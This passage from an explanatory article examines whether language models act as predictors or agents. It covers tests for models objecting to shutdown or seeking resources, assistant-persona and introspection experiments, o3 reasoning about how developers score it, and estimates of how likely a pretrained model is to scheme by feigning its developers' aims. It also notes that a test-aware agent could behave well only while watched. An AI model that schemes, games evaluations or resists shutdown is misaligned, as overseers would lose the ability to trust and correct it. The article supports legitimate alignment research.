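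They also propose measuring signs of agency, such as whether a model's answers object to shutdown or express a desire for more resources. A high score alone would be weak evidence of agency, since a predictor imitating an ambitious person would also express a desire for money. They would therefore compare the model with humans. A score well above the human level would be some evidence that the model isn't just predicting a human, though it could still be predicting a character who is more goal-driven than any human.

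A commenter on the proposal was skeptical of all these signs, arguing that saying "I want money" doesn't steer the world toward anything. The commenter expected a hidden agent to reveal itself by departing from good predictions in ways that consistently served some goal. Hubinger replied that the tests mostly measure how agentic the predicted character is, which also matters because nobody wants a predictor that imitates a hostile agent. Neither side's test would catch an agent that knew about the test and behaved well.

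### The Assistant as a character

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from research on assistant personas. Marks and colleagues believe that later training mostly refines one simulated character, which would explain why training on insecure code makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations. If training taught only isolated habits, we would not expect the model's behavior in those conversations to change.

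G. and Lindsey accept this as a natural starting point but think that training changes the model's relationship to the character. Asked to "think of a food", a base model gives answers that range over many foods, as a predictor's should. The assistant version of Llama-3.1-70B tends to choose one food, and does so before writing its first word. G. and Lindsey then started the model's answer with "Haggis is" and asked it whether someone had inserted those words. Across five subjects, the model reported an insertion with probability 0.56 to 0.99.

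Next, they replaced the model's stored internal state for the question with the state it would have had if the user had asked about haggis. The probability that the model reported an insertion fell below 0.01 for four of the five subjects and to 0.16 for the fifth. The model was evidently comparing the text with what it had meant to write. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that models check their outputs against earlier intentions.

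This looks more like acting than predicting, but a defender of the hypothesis could reply that a predictor conditioned on one very consistent character would also be more certain about that character's next words, and might represent the character's plans in order to predict them. G. and Lindsey found that putting text in the chat format had only a modest effect on the base model, so an ordinary prompt of that kind doesn't reproduce the result, though an optimized soft prompt might. Fine-tuning on fixed examples was also enough to produce the self-recognition effect, so the model didn't need to learn from the results of its own actions.

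G. found another sign that the Assistant is more than one character among many. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judged authorship while playing 22 roles. As a pirate, it claimed a dragon's summaries as its own with a probability of 0.97, but as a dragon it claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30. In the more colorful roles, the best predictor of a claim was how much more certain the model was on the text in that role than as the Assistant, and comparisons with any other role predicted claims less well. If this carries over to other questions about authorship, an assistant imitating a human researcher may still treat the Assistant as the main alternative author. The evidence is correlational and comes from one 2024 model.

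### Training on long tasks

Reinforcement learning on long tasks is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis than training on human feedback is. A developer lets the model work for many steps, writing and running code, and rewards it if the final result passes. Formally, this is still a conditional, with "the task succeeded" replacing "the rater approved" in the formula. But the model's actions determine what it sees next, and training favors actions that bring about success, whereas a system that only predicted what usually happens in a coding session would often predict failure.

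Bengio and colleagues argue that models can acquire agency even earlier. A model that learns to imitate people plausibly also learns to imitate human drives such as self-preservation, and rewarding its answers for their effect on human raters then selects for answers that influence people. They therefore do not consider a base model a safe starting point, and they think feedback makes it worse. Their argument is theoretical, and a defender of predictive models can answer that predicting a person's drives is different from having them.

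The measurements point in the same direction but don't settle the matter. Li and colleagues cite a finding that reinforcement learning on capabilities was enough to make OpenAI's o3 start reasoning about how its developers would test and score it. Such reasoning is obviously useful to a system rewarded for passing tests but does little to help predict ordinary text. The conditioning hypothesis may still describe lightly trained chat models fairly well. It now needs positive evidence for models that have had long reinforcement learning on tasks, and nobody has produced the matching prompts that would provide it.

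### How likely a pretrained model is to scheme

A scheming model pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can pursue its own later. In an online discussion after the paper came out, Hubinger recalled that he had thought scheming about 1% likely in a model with only pretraining or light training after it. A critic replied that this figure was not in the paper, and that Hubinger had earlier given 30% for deceptive language models if language modeling were the first path to transformative AI. Hubinger answered that the 30% included models with much more training on top, where the conditioning hypothesis fails. He agreed that 1% was too low and settled on about 5%. He had given 5% to 10% in a talk.

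The critic also estimated around 5%, for a model that could replace all human experts through pretraining alone. Such a model would have to do a great deal of reasoning internally, where nobody could read it, and the critic thought something strange might be happening there.

They disagreed more about the reasons, including the paper's argument that prediction is a simple goal. The critic asked why "someone collected the data in exactly this way" should be simpler than "someone rated the answers in exactly this way", and doubted that a model would form such a precise view of its training before its abilities far exceeded those of humans. The critic thought it more plausible that pretrained models would be safer because they know less about their situation and don't plan as far ahead.

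These are personal estimates that no experiment supports. They also concern a kind of model that may never exist, because developers now add extensive further training long before pretraining alone could produce a model capable of replacing an expert.

### Measuring the assumed author

None of the results above shows whether a conditional changes which author a model predicts. To test this directly, an experimenter could take documents of increasing quality, some by humans and some by AIs, with nothing in the text that identifies the author. The experimenter would give a base model each document several times: alone, after reports of a chip shortage, with an old date, and after a log showing that nobody read the answer. Another run would put an unrelated disaster report of the same length before the document, since any long preamble might change the result. The experimenter would then add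 the start of an author label and record the probabilities the model assigns to a human author and to an AI author.

For a conditional c, the quantity of interest is the change in the log-odds of a machine author:

Δ(c) = ln [P(AI | document, c) / P(human | document, c)] − ln [P(AI | document) / P(human | document)]

A successful no-AI conditional makes Δ negative. If a chip shortage lowered the probability of an AI author from 20% to 5%, Δ would be about −1.6. Under the theory, Δ should also rise again as the reported disaster becomes less probable, and sooner for impressive documents than for ordinary ones. Hubinger and colleagues proposed a similar comparison, ranging from a fall in chip production to the claim that every AI had melted.

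A label may not be enough, because a prompt can change the year that a model names while its verbs still imply another, and the same could happen with the author. The test would also need to measure which author the model's continuation implies, or probe the model's internal activations, as Karvonen did for chess ratings. It would also have to separate hostile AIs from ordinary chatbots, which is much harder because the probability of a hostile author may be 1 in 10,000 or less, and a small error in the label's probability would far exceed that. Repeating the test on the assistant built from the same base model would show how much the later training changes the answer.

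Nobody appears to have published such a test for either kind of model. The closest is the grid of roles in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, but there an assistant is asked only whether it wrote a text itself, and the grid varies the role the model plays rather than the world the text comes from.
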